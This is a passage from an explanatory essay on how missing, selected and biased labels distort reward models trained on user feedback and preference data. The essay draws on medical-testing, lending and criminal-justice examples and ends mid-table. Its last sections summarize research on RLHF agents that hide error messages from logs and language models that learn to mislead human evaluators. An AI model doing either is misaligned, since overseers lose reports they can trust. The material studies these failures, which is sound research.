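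A dashboard, however, shows thumbs up and thumbs down per answer, which are the products q × r₊ and (1 − q) × r₋. To extract the reaction rates, the operator has to know q, which the method is supposed to estimate. The paper acknowledges this and suggests assuming that q is about 50 percent. It argues that this assumption does little harm because the priors are wide enough to cover any q between 30 and 70 percent. It calls that range wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, but q is 83 percent in its own example.

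The shortcut is also circular. The example chatbot's dashboard would show 1.6 percent thumbs up and 2 percent thumbs down. An operator who assumes that half the users are satisfied would calculate r₊ as 3.2 percent and the ratio of reaction rates as 1.25. Dividing 1.6 by 3.2 then gives back the assumed satisfaction rate of 50 percent. This happens with any pair of counts. The priors' width allows for other satisfaction rates, but the counts within a topic provide no information that would move the estimate towards the true one.

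The simulation did not expose this weakness because the priors were about right. The prior for r₊ was centered at 7 percent, exactly the middle of the range from which the simulator drew its rates, and the authors say they calibrated it on the simulator's history. The prior for the ratio was centered at 2.5, close to the typical factor of about 3 at the 10:1 setting. The experiment therefore shows that good outside knowledge of reaction rates can reduce the error, but not that a dashboard can supply this knowledge.

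When such knowledge is lacking, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding more data about why values are missing or trying different assumptions to see how much the result changes. For the deployment with 34 percent positive reactions, the implied satisfaction rate is 51 percent if dissatisfied users react twice as readily as satisfied ones, 72 percent if five times as readily, and 84 percent if ten times. An honest report would give this whole range unless the operator can rule part of it out, for example by paying people to judge a random sample of answers.

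### What is known about who reacts

Recent studies measure how often users react but not how that rate depends on their satisfaction. Nam and colleagues followed developers at Google, who rated about 2 percent of their conversations. The roughly 200 ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so a standard error that treats each rating as independent will be too small. The study left out people who had made ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, so its figures do not describe users who tried the assistant and gave up. For deployed systems in general, Morandi and Viswanathan cite feedback rates of 0.5 to 5 percent, with some topics getting 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others, but these numbers again come from their earlier disclosure.

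Feedback that users type is also mostly negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tracked such feedback by hand annotation in conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Negative feedback was frequent in later turns, and positive feedback was rare. Feedback was concentrated late in the conversation in LMSYS but spread more evenly in WildChat. A team that collects ratings only after the first answer could therefore miss much of the dissatisfaction. Positive feedback isn't always a sign of good behavior, since the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average in both collections.

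The BlenderBot data allow a rough estimate of the missing ratio because crowdworkers rated both messages that users reacted to and messages they didn't. If we treat the crowdworkers' ratings as the true labels, users reacted to about 7 percent of bad messages and 3 percent of good ones, a ratio of about 2, far below the 9.5 in the Cisco example. Neither figure is a safe default for another product. Crowdworkers and BlenderBot's users often disagreed, and the interface may also affect the ratio. *Feedback by Design* (2026) tested whether extra prompts and guidance could lower four barriers that keep people from giving feedback to conversational agents. If such changes work, they alter the reaction rates, so an estimate made before a redesign may no longer apply.

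Some silent users may also have no opinion to record. The theory of missing data assumes that every item has a true label Y*, even if nobody recorded it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this assumption for human feedback. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, in which people often answered questions about political issues without holding stable views and gave nearly random answers when asked again months later. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. On contested questions of value, however, a pop-up that forces every user to choose thumbs up or thumbs down would fill the gaps in the log partly with opinions made up on the spot.

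### When the gap itself is informative

Missing labels are an obstacle, but their pattern can also be useful evidence. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so we can learn something about a patient from the order before the result arrives. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones.

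Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined this on a much larger scale. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, having an order for the test was itself associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were less likely to survive for 211 of those tests and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups.

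The team then compared how well a test's result and the timing of the doctor's order predicted survival. One set of models used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as abnormal. Another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the same test was last done. Either kind of information improved on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of them, or 68 percent.

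White blood cell counts are an example. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 percent. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0 percent surviving after a low count and 91.4 percent after a high one. This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the pattern.

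The laboratory values were still useful. For 60 percent of the tests with a repeat measurement, a model with both timing and result beat a model with either alone. Much of the advantage of timing came from the interval between repeat tests. When the models used only a single test, the hour and the result were about equally likely to be the best predictor. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models. They warn that a model built on timing patterns may work only at the hospitals where those patterns arose, because another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

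How much a chatbot team can learn from silence depends on how often users react. In the example, 80 percent of all users are satisfied and so are 81 percent of the silent ones, so the team learns almost nothing from silence. If the app pressed users for ratings until 30 percent of satisfied and 90 percent of dissatisfied users responded, 97 percent of the silent users would be satisfied. A team can also use behavior logged for every user, such as conversation length. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones.

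Agniel and colleagues could work out what a test at 4 am meant because the hospitals' records showed who was still alive whether or not a doctor had ordered the test. A chatbot log records no such outcome for silent users. Before treating silence as a sign of satisfaction, a team needs to find out how satisfied some of those users were.

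## Overlap and confounding: comparisons nobody was asked to make

Even if users gave an honest judgment on every pair of answers they saw, a reward model would still have to score kinds of answers that nobody compared, for people who never saw them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference. In a drug trial, researchers ask what would have happened if a patient had taken the other drug. Here, the question is which response a person would have preferred after a different prompt or from a different pair. Everyone has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair, but the dataset records only the choices on pairs that people saw.

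### What has to hold

Three conditions are together enough to learn the average potential choice from the recorded ones.

Consistency means the recorded choice is the one the person would make on that prompt and pair. It fails if an app cuts off long answers on phones, because the user then judges a different text from the one in the log.

No unobserved confounding means that no variable missing from the data affects both which items a person judges and what that person prefers. Annotators who receive prompts at random meet this condition, but users who write their own prompts may not.

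Overlap, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar often call positivity, means that every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

When all three conditions hold, an item's average potential choice equals its average recorded choice, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts that average into a score gap.

Overlap is unattainable in practice for raw text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^235 different 50-word answers. A language model may give each one a tiny probability, but almost none will ever appear in a dataset, and those that do will usually appear only once.

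*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes a related difficulty in measuring how one attribute of a text affects readers. Suppose we want to know whether polite emails get more replies. The words of an email determine whether it is polite, so an analyst who adjusts for every word has no comparable emails that differ in politeness. The paper proposes learning a summary of the text that keeps what is needed to remove confounding and discards enough of the rest to restore overlap.

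Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a similar idea for preferences. They assume that a limited set of features determines how much a person likes a response. These include features of the prompt, such as its topic, and of the response, such as its length or correctness. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features, so a reward model can score a new answer about carpets if people have compared other answers with the same combination.

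This is a much weaker requirement, but ordinary data can still violate it. Complete answers tend to be long, so few pairs contain one that is both complete and short. Professional questions tend to get formal answers, so few pairs show what people think of casual answers to them. The reward model also has to learn the features themselves from the same data, and it may learn length when people cared about completeness.

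### Doctors who ask and judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts, who ask more niche questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. The numbers below are invented. In each comparison, the user who wrote the question chooses between a technical answer and a plain one.

| Question | Who asks | Comparisons | Prefer the technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
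| Niche | Doctors | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Niche | Other users | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Everyday | Doctors | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Everyday | Other users | 450 | 135 (30%) |

In this example, the topic has no effect on what anyone prefers. But the technical answer wins 75 percent of the time on niche questions and 35 percent on everyday ones, so a reward model whose only input is the text learns to favor technical answers to niche questions. A patient who asks about a rare diagnosis they have just received will get an answer full of jargon, although patients prefer the plain answer 70 percent of the time.

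75 percent is the right prediction for the next niche question if the same mix of people keeps asking. It becomes wrong when the company opens the app to more patients, or when it wants to serve the patients it already has.

If the team had assigned questions to users at random, the technical answer would have won 55 percent of the time on both topics. Random assignment removes the confounding, but the average still describes neither doctors nor patients. To serve both, the team has to record who is a doctor and fit each group's preferences separately. The 50 niche comparisons by non-doctors would then give the correct 30 percent, with a standard error of about 6 points.

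Now suppose that only doctors ask niche questions and only other users ask everyday ones. In the log, doctors prefer the technical answer 80 percent of the time and other users prefer it 30 percent of the time. Doctors may like technical answers, or everyone may like them on niche topics. Both explanations fit the data, and recording who is a doctor does not help, because occupation and topic always change together. Overlap has failed, and more data from the same app will not separate the explanations.

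### When two qualities rise together

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much weak overlap harms reward models, using UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated for truthfulness, instruction-following, and other qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and labeled every pair of answers by that rule. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs that varied in how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction-following. At a correlation of 0.9, the more truthful answer nearly always followed instructions better too. The reward models were trained on the texts and labels, without the ratings.

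The test pairs were all new to the models. Familiar pairs had the same correlation as the training set. In reversed pairs, one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on reversed pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

When one answer is better on both qualities, any rule that gives each quality some weight will pick it, so we can't learn anything about the weights from that pair. We can learn about them only from conflicting pairs, where each answer is better on one quality. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 50 percent at a correlation of 0, but only 14 percent at 0.9, or about 2,200 of the 15,000 pairs.

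Reversed pairs are harder even without any correlation in training, with accuracy 4.8 points lower than on familiar pairs. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowered accuracy by another 6.7 points on reversed pairs, but by only 1.7 on familiar ones. As with the lender's model, a test on held-back data would show almost no sign of this problem. The correlation of 0.6 is realistic, because across all of UltraFeedback it is 0.63.

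Every training set here contained some conflicting pairs, so unlimited data would have identified the weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore describe the loss as a statistical problem caused by too few informative pairs. If the correlation had been perfect, no amount of data would have identified the weights.

### When the prompt determines the standard

Their other experiment came closer to a complete failure of overlap. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with two parts. In one, people asked a model for help and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful behavior and judged the responses for harmlessness. Nobody judged how helpful the responses to the provocative prompts were, but a reward model may need to predict this, for example when a locksmith asks a question that looks like a burglar's.

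Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for these missing judgments, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary the overlap. They trained on 30,000 pairs at a time and changed the share in which the prompt type matched the labeler's objective from 100 percent (as in the original data) to 50 percent (where the two are unrelated).

They compared three designs, all of which were given the labeler's objective. The base model takes the objective as an extra input. The multihead model compresses the text into a shared representation and passes it to one of two scoring heads, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training penalizes the representation when the prediction is correct, which pushes it to drop signs of the prompt type that don't affect preferences. The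 table gives accuracy on mismatched test pairs, such as provocative prompts judged for helpfulness.

| Matched pairs in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When trained without any mismatched pairs, every model did only slightly better than chance on them. The adversarial model did worst of the three, although it was the best on matched pairs, with 68.4 percent accuracy against 64.1 for the base model. An engineer who chose a model by its accuracy on ordinary held-out data would therefore have chosen the one that did worst on mismatched pairs.

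A little overlap helped the adversarial model a lot. When 3,000 of the 30,000 pairs were mismatched, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, more than half of its gain from an even mix. The base model gained only 1 point from the same pairs. A better-designed model can thus learn more from a few comparisons of the missing kind, but it still needs some of them.

Both training and testing used synthetic labels for mismatched pairs, so the exact accuracies may differ with human judges. The experiment also made the task easier by giving the models each labeler's objective, which a chatbot log rarely contains.

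Overlap matters even when a team has recorded the confounder. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO to adjust for the labeler's objective in HH-RLHF and for the forum in a dataset of Reddit votes. The modified method adds this context to the prompt and averages over the possible contexts, which statisticians call backdoor adjustment. Its accuracy on held-out choices was 3 to 6 points higher than DPO's on the Reddit data and 1 to 3 points higher on HH-RLHF.

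But the average over contexts includes choices that nobody made, such as which response to a provocative prompt is more helpful. The training procedure fills these in by reusing the recorded choice under every context, as if both groups of labelers would have picked the same response. The held-out choices come from the same data, so the higher accuracy on them does not show that the model learned what the other group would prefer.

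### Learning from votes and clicks

Companies also record what people do after seeing a text, such as voting, clicking or booking. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes titles for Airbnb listings. Listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings, mainly because they are cheap. A model trained on the bookings may learn to use the word in the title of a luxury property. Price is the confounder, since it affects both the title and the bookings.

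Loghmani tested how easily a model picks up such a pattern, using answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Questions and answers posted on Mondays get higher scores, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model to prefer higher-scored answers. In pairs where exactly one answer was posted on a Monday, the Monday answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 52 percent.

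Before preference training, the model had already learned to imitate the site's answers, and 13.7 percent of its own answers contained the word "Happy". After DPO, 21.2 percent did. The formula for the optimal policy predicts a rise of roughly this size. The win counts imply a small score gap, 0.077, but the formula divides it by the penalty strength τ, which was 0.1 in this experiment. The gap therefore multiplies the odds of using the word by e^0.77, or about 2.2, which would raise the rate to about 26 percent.

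Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributes to the outcome, subtracts that amount, and trains the reward model on the remainder. The estimate comes from an instrumental variable, something that changes the confounder and affects the outcome only through it.

In a simulation with sports headlines, a headline's true quality was how positive it sounded, and the recorded score added a bonus for popular teams. When popularity was unrelated to tone, a model trained on the raw score wrote more positive headlines but also mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular ones, about twice as often as before. DeconfoundLM produced more positive headlines (0.84 against 0.73) and mentioned those teams less often than before training.

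In a harder version, sad news drew more readers. Popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of positive tone and had a weight of 0.1 in the score, so each unit added 1 point for quality and subtracted 1.05 for popularity. The raw score then barely reflected true quality.

| Training signal | Average tone, harder version |
|---|---|
| None (imitation of existing headlines) | 0.48 |
| Raw score | 0.49 |
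| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.85 |
| True quality plus noise | 0.88 |

Giving the model the popularity figure hardly helped. A likely reason is weak overlap, since few headlines were both positive and popular. A later workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that DeconfoundLM also scored over 16 percent higher on the simulated objective than methods that force the reward to ignore the confounder.

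The simulation suits the method, because the confounder is recorded and its effect is simply additive. A chatbot company can subtract the effect of the weekday, but not the effect of a user's expertise if it never recorded that expertise. In that case, even a small randomized dataset is valuable. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) combined such a dataset with a large confounded one. Its method still worked when all the confounded labels were reversed, while a method that used only the confounded data got much worse.

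### Coverage in preference training

In offline preference training, the set of judged pairs is fixed in advance. Theorists who study it call overlap "coverage" and measure it by dividing the probability that a policy gives to a response by that response's probability under the distribution that produced the training pairs. If a new policy writes a certain kind of answer 100 times as often as the old one did, small errors in scoring that kind of answer matter 100 times as much.

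Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs this ratio to be bounded for every possible policy, a condition they call global coverage. The carpet question shows why. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often and never gives answer C, which recommends bleach. With a score gap of 0.8 and τ at 0.4, the best policy gives A 88 percent of the time and B 12 percent. But a policy that gives A 8.8 percent of the time, B 1.2 percent and C 90 percent has exactly the same DPO loss. Nobody compared C with anything, so the loss depends only on how the odds between A and B have changed from the reference model.

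Song and colleagues' proof makes a stricter assumption than this example does. They assume that the policy's implied scores for A and B are almost exactly right, including their overall level, and show that some probability can still end up on C. The KL penalty for a response that the reference model never produces is infinite, so DPO cannot guarantee any level of performance.

Training with a separate reward model requires less coverage. The algorithm measures the KL penalty on the policy's own new answers, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to drift towards bleach. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the final divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/τ. The data then need to cover only policies within that divergence, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage.

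Local coverage can still be poor. A policy with a KL divergence of only 0.5 from the reference model can give 10 percent of its answers in a form that the reference model uses less than once in 1,000 answers. Annotators would have seen very few answers in that form. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about its own guarantee, which limits KL divergence but still has to assume good coverage within that limit.

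Song and colleagues also tested HyPO, a hybrid of the two approaches that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on the policy's own new answers. When they used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference ones 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for DPO, and the KL divergence was 49 rather than 69. HyPO needs no additional human judgments. It keeps the policy closer to answers like those people have judged, but it provides no information about other kinds of answers.

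Another approach is pessimism, which favors answers the data support well over answers whose high scores are uncertain. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), a reward model with pessimism needs the data to cover only the policy the team wants to match, while DPO needs coverage of all policies. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on a variant of DPO that adds a term to the loss so that it also needs coverage of only that policy. A drawback of pessimism is that an excellent kind of answer will stay rare if nobody compared it.

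Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculated the gain from collecting new judgments on the policy's own answers after each round. They measure coverage on features, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do, because the ratio for exact texts can be far larger. To get within an error ε, any method restricted to pairs from the original model needs a number of judgments proportional to C/ε² in the worst case, where C measures how badly those pairs cover the target. With new judgments each round, a number proportional to C × ln(1/ε) is enough. At an error of 0.01, the factors that multiply C are 10,000 and 4.6. These figures leave out constants and assume that the features are known and that judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Even so, the difference is large enough to explain why fresh comparisons help so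 much.

### Can a large pretrained model fill the gaps?

Pretrained models have learned a great deal about text, so they can sometimes infer preferences for answers that nobody compared. Suppose people compare only 300-word answers with 200-word ones, and the shorter answer wins by a score gap of 0.8. If scores change linearly with length, a 100-word answer would beat the 200-word one by another 0.8. Song and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even though it never appears in the data.

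But the straight line is an assumption. If people like 200 words best, the same comparisons would come out the same way, but the 100-word answer would be worse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this mistake in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was an improvement. The learned reward kept increasing past the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. The reward model predicted 97.6 percent of held-out preferences correctly, but the robot succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent when it trained on the true reward.

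That reward model had no pretraining, so it is weak evidence about language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's reward models drew on pretraining, because they took their inputs from Llama 3 8B, and they still failed on mismatched pairs. But the team trained only a small network on top and left Llama unchanged, and fine-tuning the whole model might have worked better.

Upworthy, a news site, tested alternative headlines on randomly chosen readers. Loghmani trained some models on these comparisons and others on a single headline from each test, as if the site had never run an experiment. On new headline pairs, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest model reached 0.82 with the comparisons and 0.74 without them. Larger models did better in both cases, up to 12 billion parameters, but the gap stayed about the same. Part of the gap must come from the amount of training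 data, because the models without comparisons had only about a quarter as many headlines.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and current models may need fewer conflicting pairs to tell two qualities apart. Size does not help, though, when the data contain no such pairs. If only doctors ask niche questions, a larger model fits their 80 percent and the other users' 30 percent no better than a small one, and both explanations remain possible. A model pretrained on many complaints from patients about medical jargon may still guess correctly that patients want plain answers, because pretraining acts as a second source of data about people's preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for something similar when they note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings can make up for poor overlap in one.

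The team still needs to check a guess from pretraining, but it can't use the held-back judgments on niche questions because those all come from doctors. It could instead ask fifty patients to each compare two answers to a niche question. The standard error would be about 6 or 7 percentage points, small enough to tell 30 percent from 80 percent.

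## When a model learns the labelers' decisions instead of the truth

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still rank answers in the wrong order. With unlimited data, a flexible classifier converges to P(Y = 1 given X), the share of items like X whose recorded label is one. It ranks answers correctly only if this share puts them in the same order as P(Y* = 1 given X), the share whose correct label is one.

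### When silence counts as zero

Suppose a log stores a thumbs up as one and everything else as zero, and users press thumbs up only when they are satisfied. A one then requires a user who is satisfied and who also reacts, so the model converges to a product:

P(Y = 1 given X) = P(Y* = 1 given X) × P(S = 1 given X, Y* = 1)

The first factor is the satisfaction rate, and the second is the reaction rate among satisfied users. Dissatisfied users' reaction rate does not matter here, because the log stores their thumbs down and their silence as the same zero.

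A user who is about to log off asks a chatbot one last factual question. The chatbot could give an accurate reference answer, or it could reply vaguely and add a warm farewell. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Response | Satisfied users | Satisfied users who react | Thumbs up per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reference answer | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Warm farewell | 60% | 1% | 60 |

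The model's predicted probability is almost seven times as high for the farewell as for the reference answer, although the farewell satisfied fewer people. The reference answer satisfies 1.5 times as many users, but satisfied users react to the farewell ten times as readily as to the reference answer. The model would rank the two correctly if they reacted to the farewell less than 1.5 times as readily.

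Training can then turn this mistake into behavior. If the team uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward, the farewell scores 1.9 higher than the reference answer. With the penalty strength τ at 0.4, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the farewell against the reference answer by about 116. Meta's classifier for thumbs up, described earlier, has a target of this form. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tries to correct for the second factor.

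An engineer might instead drop the silent users and train only on thumbs up against thumbs down. The model then converges to different odds:

odds of thumbs up among reactions = odds of satisfaction × (r₊ / r₋)

As before, r₊ and r₋ are the reaction rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If the ratio r₊/r₋ is the same for every kind of answer, the scores are all off by the same constant and the ranking stays the same. In the original chatbot example, 44 percent approval is a bad estimate of satisfaction, but distorting every answer's score in the same way would not change which answer scores higher.

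The ratio differs in the farewell example. If 1 percent of dissatisfied users react to either response, the reference answer gets 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down per 10,000, or 47 percent approval. The farewell gets 60 and 40, or 60 percent, so it still scores higher.

A zero can also be the right label for an untested patient when the goal is to count detected cases. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* models doctors who want to find as many cases as possible with a given number of tests. An untested patient adds zero to that count, because nobody will detect the condition without the test. An engineer who reads the zero as a diagnosis, however, assumes that every untested patient is healthy.

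### Decision, truth or mixture

What a model learns depends on how a human decision enters the label and on what the engineer does with the blanks.

| How the label arises | What the model converges to | What it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| The label is the decision itself | P(decision given X) | The labelers' decision process |
| The label needs a decision to exist, and blanks count as zero | P(Y* = 1 given X) × P(S = 1 given X, Y* = 1) | A mixture |
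| The label needs a decision to exist, blanks are left out, and selection depends only on X | P(Y* = 1 given X), wherever there is overlap | The truth |
| Blanks are left out, but selection also depends on something unrecorded that affects the label | P(Y* = 1 given X, S = 1) | The truth about selected items, which is a mixture for items in general |

A model trained on judges' release decisions belongs in the first row. It could predict those decisions almost perfectly without containing any information about who returns to court. It would also reproduce any mistake that most judges share.

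The physician Ziad Obermeyer criticized training models on doctors' judgments in slides from MPOG (2023), a research network for anesthesia. He listed systems that read eye scans, heart tracings and pathology slides, and argued that such systems learn to automate human judgment and will spread its errors. He proposed training on test results instead. For a heart attack, the model would predict whether a catheter examination finds a blocked artery, rather than whether a doctor thinks there is one.

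This changes the problem but doesn't remove it, because doctors choose who gets the examination. The model now belongs in one of the other rows instead of the first. If doctors also act on something the record lacks, such as how ill a patient looks, that information has the same effect as the lender's unrecorded contracts.

Learning the labelers' decisions is sometimes the goal. If a company wants to know which of two poems its annotators prefer, their choice is the true label, but if it wants to know which of two tax calculations is correct, their choice is only evidence. A single preference dataset can contain both kinds of question, so a reward model trained on it may correctly learn which poems annotators prefer, but also learn which tax calculations they tend to choose instead of which are correct.

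### The stroke predictor

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) describes a medical case in which a model learned a mixture of labelers' decisions and the truth. The model predicted strokes among patients who came to an emergency department. Some of its strongest predictors had no obvious connection with the brain, such as an earlier accidental injury or a colonoscopy.

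A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor orders tests and writes down the diagnosis. People who have had a colonoscopy are more likely to go to a doctor, so a past colonoscopy can predict that a stroke will be found. The model had partly learned who seeks care and gets tested.

The product formula shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 2 percent of patients who often see doctors have a stroke, and doctors diagnose 90 percent of those strokes. Among patients who rarely see doctors, 3 percent have a stroke, but doctors diagnose only half. The records then show 18 diagnosed strokes per 1,000 patients in the first group and 15 in the second. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to examine would prioritize the lower-risk group.

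Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that errors in measured outcomes can make algorithms reproduce and even magnify mistakes in human judgment. As with the lender's model, a test on held-back records would not reveal the problem.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Engineers usually give a model every feature they have because they expect training to ignore the useless ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make the model worse when the recorded label is a biased proxy for the true one.

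The main example is a model that predicts arrests when the aim is to predict crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer offenses there to be arrested that many times. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that person is also less likely to commit another crime, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighborhood as an input will therefore make the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

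The general result covers any model that predicts the average of the proxy. Suppose the prediction changes linearly with a feature Z. If, after accounting for the other features, Z is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the truth, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error on the truth. The same holds if the signs are reversed, or if Z has no remaining correlation with the truth. But if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, more features generally help.

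The farewell example meets this condition. A model that could not tell farewells from reference answers would give both the same score, which is better than ranking them in the wrong order.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the arrest example with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one large US county. Nobody knows which of them went on to commit crimes that police never recorded, so the team simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Whenever people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend, other things being equal, a model using only age and past arrests predicted simulated crime better than one that also used heavy policing. When they were sufficiently more likely to offend, the model that included policing predicted better. The best choice of model therefore depends on an assumption about crime that the simulation cannot test.

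Their other test used a health dataset that contained both a proxy for need and a more direct measure of it. Hospitals had used predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, but Black patients often incur lower costs than equally sick white patients. The team trained two models to predict spending, one with 150 predictors and one with the 128 that remained after they removed past spending and demographic variables. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

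This is better evidence than the crime simulation because the dataset includes a measure of need, although its variables are synthetic copies designed to preserve the patterns in confidential records. The measure is also imperfect, since a patient who never sees a doctor will have no chronic disease on record. The team removed both kinds of variable together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

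A team can easily withhold metadata, such as the user's country or the time of day, from a reward model, but withholding something in the text is much harder. A model that takes the whole answer as input also gets the farewell, so the team would have to rewrite the answers or train the model to ignore the farewell.

### Labelers who look and are mistaken

Even without selection, a model can learn something other than the truth. The earlier comparison with label noise, in which people judge every item but get some wrong, assumed random errors. If people instead make the same error whenever an answer has a certain appearance, training will favor that appearance.

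Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, such as a log or a final answer. The AI system has the full information, whereas in bail and lending the human decision-maker often knows something the model does not.

If an evaluator estimates what probably happened and chooses according to expected value, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns how good each course of action looks to the evaluator on average, given what the evaluator can see.

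In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log. An empty log could mean that the assistant skipped the step or that it failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator values a skipped step at 0, a visible failure at −2 and a hidden failure at −5. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an empty log conceals a failure gives it an expected value of −0.5, which is better than the −2 for a visible failure. Training then favors hiding errors, even though a hidden failure is the worst of the three outcomes. The evaluator would prefer the visible failure only if they thought the chance of a hidden one was above 40 percent.

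The values here are invented, but Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version and trained simulated agents on either side of it. The agents switched behavior exactly at the predicted threshold.

The paper defines two ways in which this kind of training can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes evaluators overestimate it more on average and also looks better to them.
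- Overjustification means that the policy reduces how much evaluators underestimate it, but at a cost in true value. An assistant might print a long log that the user does not want, because the user would otherwise suspect that it had skipped a step.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's view is a fixed function of what happened, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must do at least one of these. Their argument also applies to DPO.

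An engineer who knew exactly what evaluators saw and believed could try to correct for this. But if two outcomes look identical to an evaluator, the choices determine only their average value, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. Many pairs of values give the same average, so the engineer can't recover the two values from the choices. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view produced it in three. The team attributes one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the choices would not determine the best policy.

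### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether real evaluators would make mistakes of this kind. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The team knew the correct answers and had a full set of tests for the programs.

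For the questions, the team used one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another trained on judgments of similar question-answering arguments. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students typically wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
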